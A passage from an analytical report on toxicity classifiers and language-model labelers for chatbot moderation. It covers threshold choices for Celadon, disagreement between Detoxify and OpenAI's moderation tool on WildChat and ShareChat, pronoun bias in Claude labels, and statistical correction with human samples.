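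## Filters and classifiers observed on real chatbot traffic

PleIAs built Celadon to clean up old books and newspapers, but other companies now use it to screen chatbot conversations. Their documents include a few direct observations of how it behaves there. Researchers have also run other classifiers over millions of logged chatbot messages, mostly without human labels. Without labels, they can measure how often a classifier flags messages and how often two classifiers disagree, but not how often either is wrong.

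### Celadon as a toxicity check for chatbots

Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing AI applications, launched a set of ready-made safety checks in *Introducing Weave Guardrails*, using Celadon to check for toxicity. The sample code withholds a chatbot's answer if Celadon flags it. The company's manual, *Evaluate using local scorers*, recommends the toxicity check for the inputs and outputs of AI systems. Weights & Biases repackaged Celadon and changed its thresholds, but kept the five categories the model had learned from old printed text.

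The company chose Celadon partly because it was the only model compared in *Toxicity Scorer* that ran reasonably fast without a graphics processor. The comparison used a dataset that OpenAI had released with its moderation tool and Wikipedia comments from a 2018 Kaggle competition. OpenAI's tool did best on every measure on both datasets. Celadon ranked second in recall and F1. A small version of Llama Guard was the best open-weights model on OpenAI's dataset but did poorly on the Kaggle comments, where it missed some "easy very toxic examples".

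A classifier trained on historical text therefore transferred better to Wikipedia comments than a guard model made for chatbots did. This isn't evidence about chat, because neither dataset is a sample of ordinary chatbot logs. OpenAI's tool also had an advantage on the first dataset because OpenAI had defined the categories behind its labels.

The company published exact scores for a second, much smaller comparison in *AI guardrails*. The code draws 50 severely toxic, 50 other toxic and 50 harmless Kaggle comments. These group sizes and the published scores are enough to work out how many comments each classifier flagged:

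| Classifier | Toxic comments flagged (of 100) | Harmless comments flagged (of 50) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 90 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Celadon | 66 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama Guard | 52 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Celadon's precision of 0.92 is high only because two thirds of the comments were toxic. It flagged 12% of the harmless ones. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, about 30% of its flags would be correct at ToxicChat's toxicity rate of 7.1%, and fewer than 3% would be correct at a rate of 0.5%. There were only fifty harmless comments, so the true false-positive rate on such comments could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Even a 5% rate would produce many false flags on a service where nearly all messages are harmless.

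### Three short messages

TrueFoundry sells a gateway through which businesses send requests to language models. Its guide, *CoreWeave Weave Guardrails Integration*, explains how to run Celadon on messages passing through the gateway. Celadon can block a user's message or a chatbot's answer, or replace either with a fixed sentence. The guide also lists cases that Celadon scores badly:

- "Hi" and "Hey" each get a 2 for race and origin. "Hello", "Hi there" and "hi" in lower case get 0.
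- "You are a worthless idiot" gets a 2 for violence.
- "I hope someone breaks her face" gets a 1 for violence.

These examples are spot checks by a vendor, TrueFoundry, which reports no error rate and no set of labelled messages. They show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Anyone can check the examples because Celadon is free to download.

The greeting is a clear case of covariate shift, since "Hi" is harmless in any kind of text. Celadon was trained on passages from books and newspapers, which are very unlike a one-word message. TrueFoundry doesn't explain why the capital letter matters. Arnett and colleagues had found that an older web classifier gave high scores to text with many capitals, and training on historical print evidently didn't remove every such problem.

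Whether Celadon blocks these messages depends on the rule that turns its scores into a decision, and there are at least four versions of that rule. One is the lenient rule that Arnett and colleagues wrote for cleaning training data. Weights & Biases loosely describes its thresholds as "3 and 7", but a single score of 3 leads only to a content warning, and a total of 7 leads to rewriting.

The scorer's own thresholds are 2 for any one category and 5 for the sum. *Toxicity Scorer* counts a category score of 2 or more as toxic, while the manual counts only scores above 2. The difference is large because scores are whole numbers, so the manual's rule amounts to a threshold of 3. Likewise, a sum of exactly 5 is toxic according to *Toxicity Scorer* but not according to the manual. TrueFoundry kept the sum threshold at 5 but raised the category threshold to 3 to stop Celadon from blocking greetings.

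The table assumes that each message scores 0 in the categories TrueFoundry doesn't mention.

| Message | Score | Arnett and colleagues | Weights & Biases, report | Weights & Biases, manual | TrueFoundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | Race and origin 2 | No treatment | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| "You are a worthless idiot" | Violence 2 | No treatment | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| "I hope someone breaks her face" | Violence 1 | No treatment | Passed | Passed | Passed |

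None of the four rules flags the threat, and the only one that flags the insult also flags the greeting. Weights & Biases writes that it lowered the thresholds partly to reduce false positives, but lowering a threshold can't do that, because every text flagged under the old thresholds is still flagged under the new ones, along with some others.

The number of false alarms from greetings depends on how often people send them. If one message in 200 is a bare "Hi" or "Hey", a threshold of 2 would produce 500 false alarms per 100,000 messages from greetings alone. That equals the number of harmful messages on a service where 0.5% of messages are harmful.

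TrueFoundry's higher threshold avoids this, and the company writes that scores of 3 reliably indicate real hate, death threats or overt slurs. That may be right about precision, but recall is more doubtful, because even on historical text Celadon gave a lower score to about a third of the passages that Llama had scored 3 for race and origin or for violence.

### A threshold for each category

The threat scores 1 and the greeting scores 2, so any single category threshold that flags the threat also flags the greeting. The same is true of a threshold on the sum. This is the ranking failure described earlier, in which moving a threshold only replaces one error with another.

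Setting a separate threshold for each category can avoid this problem, because the greeting and the threat score in different categories. A threshold of 3 for race and origin and 1 for violence flags the insult and the threat but passes "Hi". Neither Weights & Biases nor TrueFoundry offers per-category thresholds, but the scorer returns all five scores, so a developer could add the rule in a few lines of code.

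A violence threshold of 1 would probably flag far too much, though. Llama gave a violence score of exactly 1 to 21% of Celadon's training passages. Even among all two million passages it labelled, most of them harmless, about one in six scored above 0 for violence, and many of those merely describe violent events. People also ask chatbots about wars, crime novels and video games, and a classifier that reacts to descriptions of violence may well flag those messages.

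Raising the threshold for race and origin could also let homophobic text through. TrueFoundry notes that such text tends to score under race and origin instead of gender and sexuality. If a homophobic text scores a 2, the higher threshold would let it through along with the greeting, and a developer could not rely on the gender category to catch it.

A more cautious choice is thresholds of 3 for race and origin and 2 for violence, which flag the insult and pass the greeting but miss the threat. Choosing between these settings would take a few thousand labelled chat messages, because five thresholds can easily be tuned to fit three examples and still fail on other messages. For bare greetings, a short list of exempt messages would be simpler and safer than changing any threshold.

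### Two classifiers on the same conversations

TrueFoundry tested single phrases, while *WildChat* (2024) ran two classifiers over real traffic. It gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations, and gathered a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. It then scored the messages with OpenAI's moderation tool and with Detoxify, the open classifier trained on online comments. A message counted as toxic for Detoxify if it scored above 0.1. The table shows the share of messages flagged.

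| WildChat messages | Detoxify (%) | OpenAI (%) | Either (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From users | 8.12 | 6.05 | 10.46 | 3.73 |
| From the chatbot | 3.91 | 5.18 | 6.58 | 2.50 |

The two tools flag similar shares of user messages but often not the same messages. OpenAI's tool flagged only 46% of the user messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged 62% of those that OpenAI's tool flagged. The tools agree on 93% of user messages, but mostly because most messages are harmless and neither tool flags them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.49 for users' messages and 0.53 for the chatbot's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

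Some of this disagreement depends on the threshold. A cut-off of 0.1 is very low, and raising it would reduce Detoxify's flags and change the overlap. The tools also measure different things. Detoxify was trained on ratings of rude and hateful comments, while OpenAI's tool has separate categories for sexual content, self-harm and violence. OpenAI's tool may therefore flag an explicit story with no hostility in it while Detoxify does not, and both may be correct by their own definitions.

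### Whether users or chatbots appear more toxic

*ShareChat* contains 142,808 conversations that people chose to share publicly from five chatbot services. The paper applies the same two tools, with the same threshold for Detoxify, to the messages in languages that Detoxify supports, about 73% of the total.

| Service | Users, Detoxify (%) | Users, OpenAI (%) | Chatbot, Detoxify (%) | Chatbot, OpenAI (%) |
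|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The researchers conclude that users' messages are generally more toxic than chatbots' answers. Detoxify's scores support this on every service except Claude. But OpenAI's tool flags a slightly larger share of answers than of user messages overall, and does so on every service except Gemini. A developer who ran only one of these tools would not see that the other gives the opposite overall result.

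WildChat has part of the same pattern. Detoxify flags more user messages than OpenAI's tool does, and OpenAI's tool flags more answers. *ShareChat* suggests that the two tools are calibrated differently for the two styles of writing, which seems plausible because Detoxify's training comments resemble what a rude user might type more than they resemble an assistant's prose. Length could also contribute. Answers in *ShareChat* average 1,115 tokens and user messages 135, so answers contain more text that a classifier could flag. Human labels for a few hundred messages of each kind could show whether Detoxify misses toxic answers or OpenAI's tool flags harmless ones.

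The tools also differ on which chatbot gives the most toxic answers. Detoxify puts Claude first, at 6.4% of answers, and OpenAI's tool puts Grok first, at 6.3%. The roughly 240 Claude answers that Detoxify flagged came from only about 45 of the 946 Claude conversations (4.8%). A handful of long role-plays could account for most of them, and one more or one fewer such conversation could change the ranking.

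Chatbot answers tend to score higher when the user's messages do, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 across services and tools. Chatbots may give hostile users worse answers, but both scores also partly reflect the topic, which the user and chatbot usually share. A chatbot would produce the same correlation by summarising a violent news story, translating an insult or politely declining while repeating the user's words.

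### Flag rates depend on who is chatting and what is counted

A third large collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, has flags from only one classifier. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered its million conversations with 25 language models from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. They ran OpenAI's tool on every message and found at least one flag in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. About 62% of these had a flag for sexual content, 39% for harassment and 17% for violence, and a conversation could have more than one kind of flag.

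The share of flagged conversations varied widely between models that should attract similar questions. A user message was flagged in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Presumably people sought out the larger model for certain purposes, or a few people used it very heavily. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of nearly identical prompts that somebody may have submitted by script. The flag rate on such a site therefore depends partly on its heaviest users.

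Zeng and colleagues say that using one classifier throughout prevents model-specific detectors from distorting comparisons between models in this collection. But a single classifier can still be more accurate on one model's text than on another's, as Perspective was in HateBench.

Flag rates are hard to compare across collections because the ranking can depend on whether messages or conversations are counted. *WildChat* reports that OpenAI's tool flagged 3.08% of users' messages and 4.12% of the models' answers in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *ShareChat* reports lower figures for its own collection, 2.9% and 3.2%, and presents them as a sign that the collection is less toxic. But the tool flagged something in 9.4% of *ShareChat*'s conversations, compared with 5.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *ShareChat*'s conversations are more than twice as long on average, so each has more chances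 to contain a flagged message.

With 1,000 examples, the difference between 3.08% and 2.9% is also well within sampling error. The gap between *ShareChat* and WildChat's 6.05% is much larger and probably reflects a real difference in flag rates, but it has several possible causes. *ShareChat* acknowledges that people are unlikely to share their most embarrassing conversations. The conversations also come from different years, and OpenAI has revised its tool over that time, including a new version released in August 2023 while Zheng and colleagues were still collecting data.

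### Comparisons with human judgements

Human judgements of logged messages are rare, and the available ones support narrower conclusions than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues noticed many harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had not flagged, and warned that its recall might be low. They hand-labelled 110 messages that one version of the tool had missed and tested other models on them. The tool's next version had an F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.

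This set proves that the older version missed harmful messages, but it can't show what share it missed. The researchers chose messages it had failed to flag, so its recall on the set is zero by construction. The newer version probably shares many of the older one's weaknesses, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 somewhat unfair. The researchers also used the newer version to judge whether 50 jailbreak prompts had worked on various models. It flagged GPT-4's answers to 34% of the prompts and Llama 2's answers to 16%. If it missed an answer that gave harmful instructions in neutral prose, that jailbreak would count as a failure.

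An earlier paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), used human labels on a much larger scale. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and, as the assistant, most of the answers. Volunteers also marked messages as hate speech, sexual content or otherwise inappropriate. On 115,153 messages, the researchers found that each of these labels correlated with at least one of Detoxify's six scores, and each score with at least one label.

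The correlation shows that Detoxify's scores agree to some extent with human judgments, but not that any particular threshold gives an acceptable error rate. Volunteers wrote most of the "assistant" messages, so the result provides little evidence about how Detoxify performs on a language model's answers.

Köpf and colleagues also compared 3,422 messages that moderators had deleted with 71,359 that they had kept. Detoxify's average obscenity score was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for kept ones. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.39% and 0.18%. The researchers took this as evidence that the moderators had done their work well. The agreement is reassuring, but it can't validate both Detoxify and the human judgments at once, because the researchers had just used human labels to check Detoxify.

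Even the deleted messages had very low scores on average. Moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and deleting a message removed all the replies below it, including harmless ones. The researchers concluded that scores from a classifier like Detoxify are not enough to decide which messages to remove. That conclusion was sensible in 2023, and nothing in the later logs contradicts it.

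### What flags can reveal about errors

When two classifiers disagree about a message, one of them must be wrong by any single standard, so their disagreement rate sets a minimum for their combined error rate even without gold labels. Detoxify and OpenAI's tool disagree on 6.7% of WildChat's user messages, so their error rates on the full set of user messages add up to at least 6.7%. This figure doesn't show how the errors are divided between them, and both can be wrong when they agree. For example, if both pass a friendly request for a note that tricks an aunt out of her PIN, it will be logged as harmless.

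*WildChat* checked some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Detoxify alone flagged 4.4% of user messages. If at least half of the messages flagged by each tool alone were toxic, OpenAI's tool missed toxic messages amounting to at least 2.2% of the total. It flagged 6.05%, so its recall was at most about 73%. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about 88% for Detoxify. Any toxic messages that both tools missed would lower both figures.

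Those missed messages could be estimated from the overlap between the two tools, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times, but the estimate depends on two assumptions that may not hold. Detoxify flagged 62% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. If it also flagged 62% of all toxic messages, and never flagged a harmless one, then the 8.12% of user messages it flagged would imply that about 13% were toxic. OpenAI's tool would then have a recall of 46%.

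The method requires the two tools to miss messages independently, and they almost certainly don't. Both do best on openly offensive wording and can miss the same polite requests. In ToxicChat, where people had labelled most of the messages, OpenAI's tool had a recall of 11.7%, about a quarter of the recall estimated from the overlap in WildChat. The two collections differ in their users, the version of the tool and the definition of toxicity, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a second classifier as a substitute for human labels.

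Measuring recall requires labeling messages that no tool flagged. Suppose an operator has WildChat's flag rates, where at least one of two tools flags 10.46% of user messages, and human raters find four fifths of those flags correct. The raters then read 1,000 random messages from the other 89.54%. If 20 are harmful, the two tools together catch about 82% of all harmful messages. If 60 are harmful, they catch about 61%. The flag rates and the overlap between the tools are the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell which recall figure is right without those 1,000 labels.

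## Studies of training labels written by language models

Reading thousands of chat messages is slow and often unpleasant, so many developers have a language model write the labels instead. They write a prompt that defines the harm, compare the model's answers with a small set of human labels, and run the prompt over a large corpus. They then train a classifier on those labels that is small enough to run on every message. PleIAs built Celadon this way after checking its labeler against only a handful of passages. Better-documented projects show where errors enter the process and which of them the classifier learns.

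### From a prompt to a small classifier

Mendu and colleagues followed this procedure to build a filter for web pages. They first used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to narrow a million pages to about 50,000 that might be harmful. They then used these to build a test set of 491 pages covering every topic in their scheme. Two experts labelled the test pages, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, compared with 0.45 among the crowd workers who labelled Wikipedia comments.

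The researchers then revised a stricter prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on toxic pages, measured against the experts' labels. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers don't make clear how strictly they separated the pages used to revise the prompt from those used to test it. With the same prompt, F1 fell from 0.83 for GPT-4o to 0.64 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 for Gemma 2 27B. Developers therefore have to check a labeler again if they change either the prompt or the model.

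GPT-4o labelled three million pages, and the researchers used 258,000 of them to train and test HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer's F1 for toxic pages was 0.85, but as with Celadon, that figure measures agreement with the labelling model, not with people. The labelling prompt's main weakness was pages that merely report a hateful or violent incident, and most of HarmFormer's false positives were also such pages.

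Random and systematic labeling errors affect a classifier differently. Suppose a labeler marks a random 10% of harmless pages as toxic. Nothing in the text predicts which ones, so with enough data the classifier learns to give harmless pages a score of about 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 still passes them. If the labeler instead marks most news reports of violence as toxic, the errors correlate with recognisable words, and the classifier lowers its training loss by reproducing them. A labeler that reads old words by their present meanings also makes systematic errors. With more labels from the same model, the classifier learns to reproduce these errors more precisely.

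HarmFormer, which was trained on web pages, also worked on shorter texts, with some loss. On a set of these that OpenAI released with its moderation tool, it had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the prompt that produced its training labels and 0.66 for Perspective. Its precision was 0.64, but 31% of the texts were toxic, and precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where toxic texts are rarer.

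*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard report card for pre-training data, showing the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of phrases associated with known harms. The phrase counts don't depend on the model that assigns the scores, so they offer a rough check on it. But these phrases can occur in a warning about a harm as easily as in a text that promotes it.

### How the word "you" raises toxicity labels

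The confusion over news reports concerns what a page is about. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a systematic error involving the use of "you", which is much closer to chat. They compared seven LLM labelers and seven ordinary classifiers, each at two thresholds, with crowd ratings of 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic, which made 7.6% of the comments toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all the comments, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a sample of about 60,000.

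The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that the crowd had judged non-toxic. "You" here includes "your", "yourself" and similar words.

| Labeler | Comments without "you" flagged (%) | Comments with four or more flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5 | 51.5 |
| Detoxify | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| A single human rater | 5.9 | 10.0 |

The Claude models flag more comments overall, 22% for Haiku and 27% for Sonnet. To remove that difference, Yue and Vance also set thresholds at which each language model flagged as many comments as the crowd did. All seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, so the tendency isn't unique to language models, but Detoxify flags so few harmless comments that the difference is only a few percentage points.

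Even among comments for which no rater reported any toxicity, insult or other abuse, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those that used the word four or more times. Comments that address someone may still be ruder in ways the raters overlooked, but comment length doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers replaced "you" with "they" or "them" and had the models label both versions to test whether the word itself affected the labels. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread, the change reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5% and the share Sonnet flagged from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. The results were similar when Sonnet paraphrased the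 comments, keeping "you" in one version and using the third person in the other.

This is strong evidence that the pronoun causes many of the flags, but not that all of them are mistakes. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child," which no rater called toxic, and many people would agree with Haiku. Rewriting that comment in the third person also makes it less insulting to the reader, so a lower score may be correct. Human ratings of the edited comments would have separated these cases from ones like the awesome article, but Yue and Vance did not collect them.

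The error can mislead research on how conversations develop, because people address one another more deep in a thread. Among harmless comments, "you" appears in 23% of opening comments and 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns throughout a sample removed two thirds of the difference between Haiku and the crowd.

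### Context and better prompts

Showing Haiku the comment being answered, so that it could see who "you" referred to, made its labels worse. It flagged 30.9% of replies with the earlier comment shown and 22.4% without it, and the false rise with depth grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. People were less likely to call a reply toxic when they had seen the earlier comment. For 9,903 of the replies, a separate group of raters who had seen it called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

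Pronouns explain less of the problem when Haiku is also shown the earlier comment. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise. Haiku seems to respond to the back-and-forth of an argument as well as to the pronouns.

Changes to the prompt didn't help either. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, Haiku flagged slightly fewer comments overall, but the false rise grew by 0.26 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83 points. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved agreement with the crowd, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but also made the false rise larger.

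### Why high agreement can hide a systematic error

Developers usually validate a labeler by its overall agreement with people. Yue and Vance prove that such agreement can't rule out a bias like the one involving the word "you". Kappa, a measure of agreement, depends only on how many harmful texts the labeler flags and misses, and how many harmless texts it flags and passes. Moving a false alarm from one harmless comment to another leaves these counts, and therefore kappa, unchanged.

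Suppose a labeler is given 10,000 comments, 760 of them toxic, and flags 690 of the toxic ones and 70 harmless ones. Kappa is 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. Suppose also that 300 of the harmless comments address someone, using "you" at least four times. Kappa would be the same whether all 70 false alarms fell outside this group or all fell within it, but in the second case the group's false-positive rate would be 23%.

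The same argument applies to how toxicity changes with depth in a thread. Yue and Vance calculate the two extremes by placing a labeler's correct flags and false alarms as deep in the threads as possible, then as shallow as possible. At a kappa of 0.9, a labeler that flags as many comments as the crowd does could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

These are worst cases, and agreement is still useful in practice. On six of the seven sets of text in the study, labelers with higher kappa generally distorted the trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed any trend. But when all seven language models flagged the same share of comments, the Claude models agreed best with the crowd and also distorted the trend most. Checking agreement separately for comments with and without "you" would reveal the bias, but a researcher would need to suspect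 it already to run that check.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk was highest for effects near the threshold of statistical significance, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Those models are now old, but the argument about kappa applies to any labeler that makes errors.

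### The test on chatbot dialogues

Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, introduced in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Crowd workers chatted with a bot and tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, often by using offensive language themselves or asking inappropriate questions. They marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), which reuses the data, reports that it contains about 5,800 dialogues and 79,000 turns, 40% of them offensive.

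The bias against "you" largely disappears in the dialogues. Haiku flagged safe turns that contain "you" 0.2 percentage points less often than safe turns without it. Among safe news comments, it flagged those with "you" 16.9 points more often, and with the same question the gap was 11 to 28 points on Reddit, Gab (a social network) and Wikipedia talk pages. The prompt still described the turns as comments under news articles, so the difference must come from the dialogues. One likely reason is that addressing the other party is normal in a two-party conversation, whereas "you" in a comment thread often signals an argument. At every point in the dialogues, 56% to 75% of the safe turns address the other party.

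The result does not rule out bias in chat. Safe turns with three or more "you"s still drew more flags than those with none. The researchers didn't repeat the pronoun-rewriting test on these dialogues, and their figure combines people's turns with the bots', so opposite biases in the two could cancel out. The bots date from around 2020 and mostly made small talk. A request such as "Can you write a letter to my landlord?" uses "you" differently from either small talk or a quarrel.

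Haiku's labels also gave the wrong patterns across turns in the same dialogues. By the human labels, the share of unsafe turns rises by 1.02 percentage points per turn. Haiku's toxicity ratings showed no rise, and its judgments of whether each turn was acceptable, made with the previous turn shown, showed about half of the true rise. An unsafe turn is also more likely to follow another unsafe turn by the human labels, with a risk ratio of 1.21, but less likely by Haiku's, with a ratio of 0.86. A study that used Haiku's labels to examine how chatbot conversations become unsafe would therefore reach the wrong answer even if the labels had no bias about "you".

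### From labelled comments to a chat filter

These findings suggest a problem for developers who have a language model label comments, train a small classifier on the labeled comments and then use the classifier on chats. Yue and Vance measured the labelers but did not train a classifier on their output, so what follows is inference.

A small classifier trained on Haiku's labels for news comments would probably learn that "you" is a sign of toxicity, because the link is frequent, systematic and easy to detect, like the confusion over news reports that HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o. It would probably also apply the rule to chats. Haiku can treat "you" differently in a dialogue because it was trained on an enormous range of text, but the small classifier would have no labelled dialogues to learn the exception from. It could therefore do worse than Haiku on chats, and testing Haiku on chats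 would not reveal this.

The effect on the overall error rate might be modest. About 40% of harmless news comments contain "you". Haiku flags roughly 29% of these and 12% of the rest, or 19% overall. If a classifier had the same two rates and 60% of harmless chat messages contained "you", it would flag about 22% of them. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but those remaining would still mainly affect people who address the chatbot directly.

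If this reasoning is right, developers should have the language model label chat messages instead of comments, even if they have fewer chat messages than comments. The dialogue results partly support this, at least for the word "you". Developers would still need human labels from the same chats to find the other errors.

### Machine labels with human checks

Machine labels can be very accurate when people check the ones most likely to be wrong. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) labelled 124,757 discussions between software developers. A language model with 14 billion parameters judged whether each discussion was toxic and scored eight features of its tone, such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second, much simpler model, trained on 898 human-labelled discussions, used those scores to predict when the language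 model was wrong. It selected 1,874 discussions, about 1.5%, for people to read, which took 16 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic.

The researchers then checked 5,000 discussions that the simpler model had not picked out, found 11 errors, and estimated that 99.9% of the final labels are correct. But only 0.76% of the discussions are toxic, so recall is more informative than accuracy. The language model had labelled 4,800 discussions in the sample non-toxic, and four of them were toxic, which implies about 100 missed in the whole corpus. Recall was therefore about 90% after the human review, up from about 75% before it. Because the sample contained only four misses, recall after the review could be between about 78% and 97%. The reviewers also saw the model's label and explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

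On the 898 human-labelled discussions, the simpler model found 54 of the language model's roughly 78 errors. Having people check the cases where another language model gave a different label would have found only about four. A larger model, with 120 billion parameters, still missed half of the toxic discussions.

Rahman and colleagues report that toxicity rises from 0.71% in discussions where nobody mentions another participant by name to 3.11% in those with the longest chains of such mentions. A bias toward labeling direct address as toxic could produce the same pattern, and the 5,000 checks did not compare error rates by chain length. Still, the checks suggest that few of the final toxic labels are false alarms, so the bias would have to be concentrated in a small number of discussions.

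Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, checked their labels much less. They had Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, label 20 million messages from viewers of gaming streams, showing it the previous ten seconds of chat. It labelled 2.4% of the messages toxic. Three researchers independently rated 100 messages, 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic. Their kappa with the model averaged 0.53, almost the same as the 0.55 they averaged with one another. The model's F1 was 94.5% on 5,000 labelled English texts from another source.

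This is good evidence that the model's judgements are about as close to a typical person's as another person's would be, but it doesn't tell us much about how many toxic messages the model missed. If 2% of the messages it passed were toxic, it would have missed nearly as many messages as it flagged, and recall could be no higher than about 55%. Yet a sample of 50 passed messages would contain only one toxic message on average. The single kappa also can't show whether the model and the raters disagree systematically, and the study's comparisons between games depend on that.

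### Correcting a total with a few human labels

Researchers who only need to know how common harm is can correct for a labeler's errors without finding each one. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses the machine's labels on a large set of messages and both machine and human labels on a small random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

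corrected share = share flagged by the machine in the large set − (share flagged by the machine in the sample − share flagged by people in the sample)

The term in brackets estimates the language model's bias. Suppose the model labels 100,000 chat messages, and people also label a random 1,000 from the same service and find 70 harmful. The table compares a poor labeler with a better one.

| | Poor labeler | Better labeler |
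|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the large set | 12% | 8% |
| Harmless messages flagged in the sample | 60 | 15 |
| Harmful messages missed in the sample | 10 | 5 |
| Estimated bias (percentage points) | +5 | +1 |
| Corrected share | 7% | 7% |
| Margin of error, human labels alone (points) | ±1.6 | ±1.6 |
| Margin of error, corrected (points) | ±1.6 | ±0.9 |

Both corrected figures are right on average, however biased the labeler is. Its accuracy affects only the margin of error. If p is the share flagged by the machine, n the size of the large set, m the size of the sample, d the share of messages on which people and machine disagree, and b the bias, the variance is

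p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

For the better labeler, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92/100,000 + (0.02 − 0.01²)/1,000, or about 0.00002. Its square root, 0.0045, multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.9 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 3,200 labels. The 100,000 labels from the poor labeler did not help.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the machine's labels by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the version above. With a well-chosen weight, the variance is no greater than with human labels alone. In the example, a weight of about 0.5 cuts the poor labeler's margin to ±1.2 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the language model's probability for every possible label, instead of only its top choice, can affect how much the machine labels help.

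Researchers must either choose the human-labelled sample at random or know each message's chance of selection and weight the message accordingly. The 1,874 GitHub discussions were chosen because they looked mislabelled, so treating them as a simple random sample would greatly exaggerate the language model's error rate. Yue and Vance give the comments that most affect a trend, such as those unusually deep in a thread, a higher known chance of being selected for human labelling. In their simulations, about 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity shown by Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 could not distinguish the slight fall shown by the crowd's labels from no change.

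Correcting a trend with only the labeler's overall recall and false-positive rate can increase the error. The textbook formula divides the measured trend by the difference between the two rates, which is correct if errors are equally likely everywhere. For Haiku, the measured rise of 0.93 isn't real, and dividing it by 0.46 more than doubles it.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, two of the better corrections brought false findings down to the expected rate but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. The rate of false findings was around 10% with just 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30% to 40% when human and machine labels were combined without correction. Machine labels are therefore most useful to researchers who can get enough human labels to keep the margins of error narrow.

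These methods do not fix individual labels. After the correction in the example, the poor labeler's 12,000 flags are still in the data, and around half of them are wrong. A classifier trained on those messages would learn the same systematic errors. Developers who want a better classifier have to use the human sample to find which kinds of messages the labeler gets wrong, then relabel those messages or leave them out of the training data.

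## Tests of classifiers across years and centuries

Human ratings can correct a labeler only for the period when the rated messages were written. Text keeps changing, even on a single website, and a classifier can become outdated in three ways.

People adopt new words. Few texts from before 2020 contain "doomscrolling", which means reading bad news online for hours. An older classifier may misjudge a message containing this word, but the correct label stays the same, so this is covariate shift.

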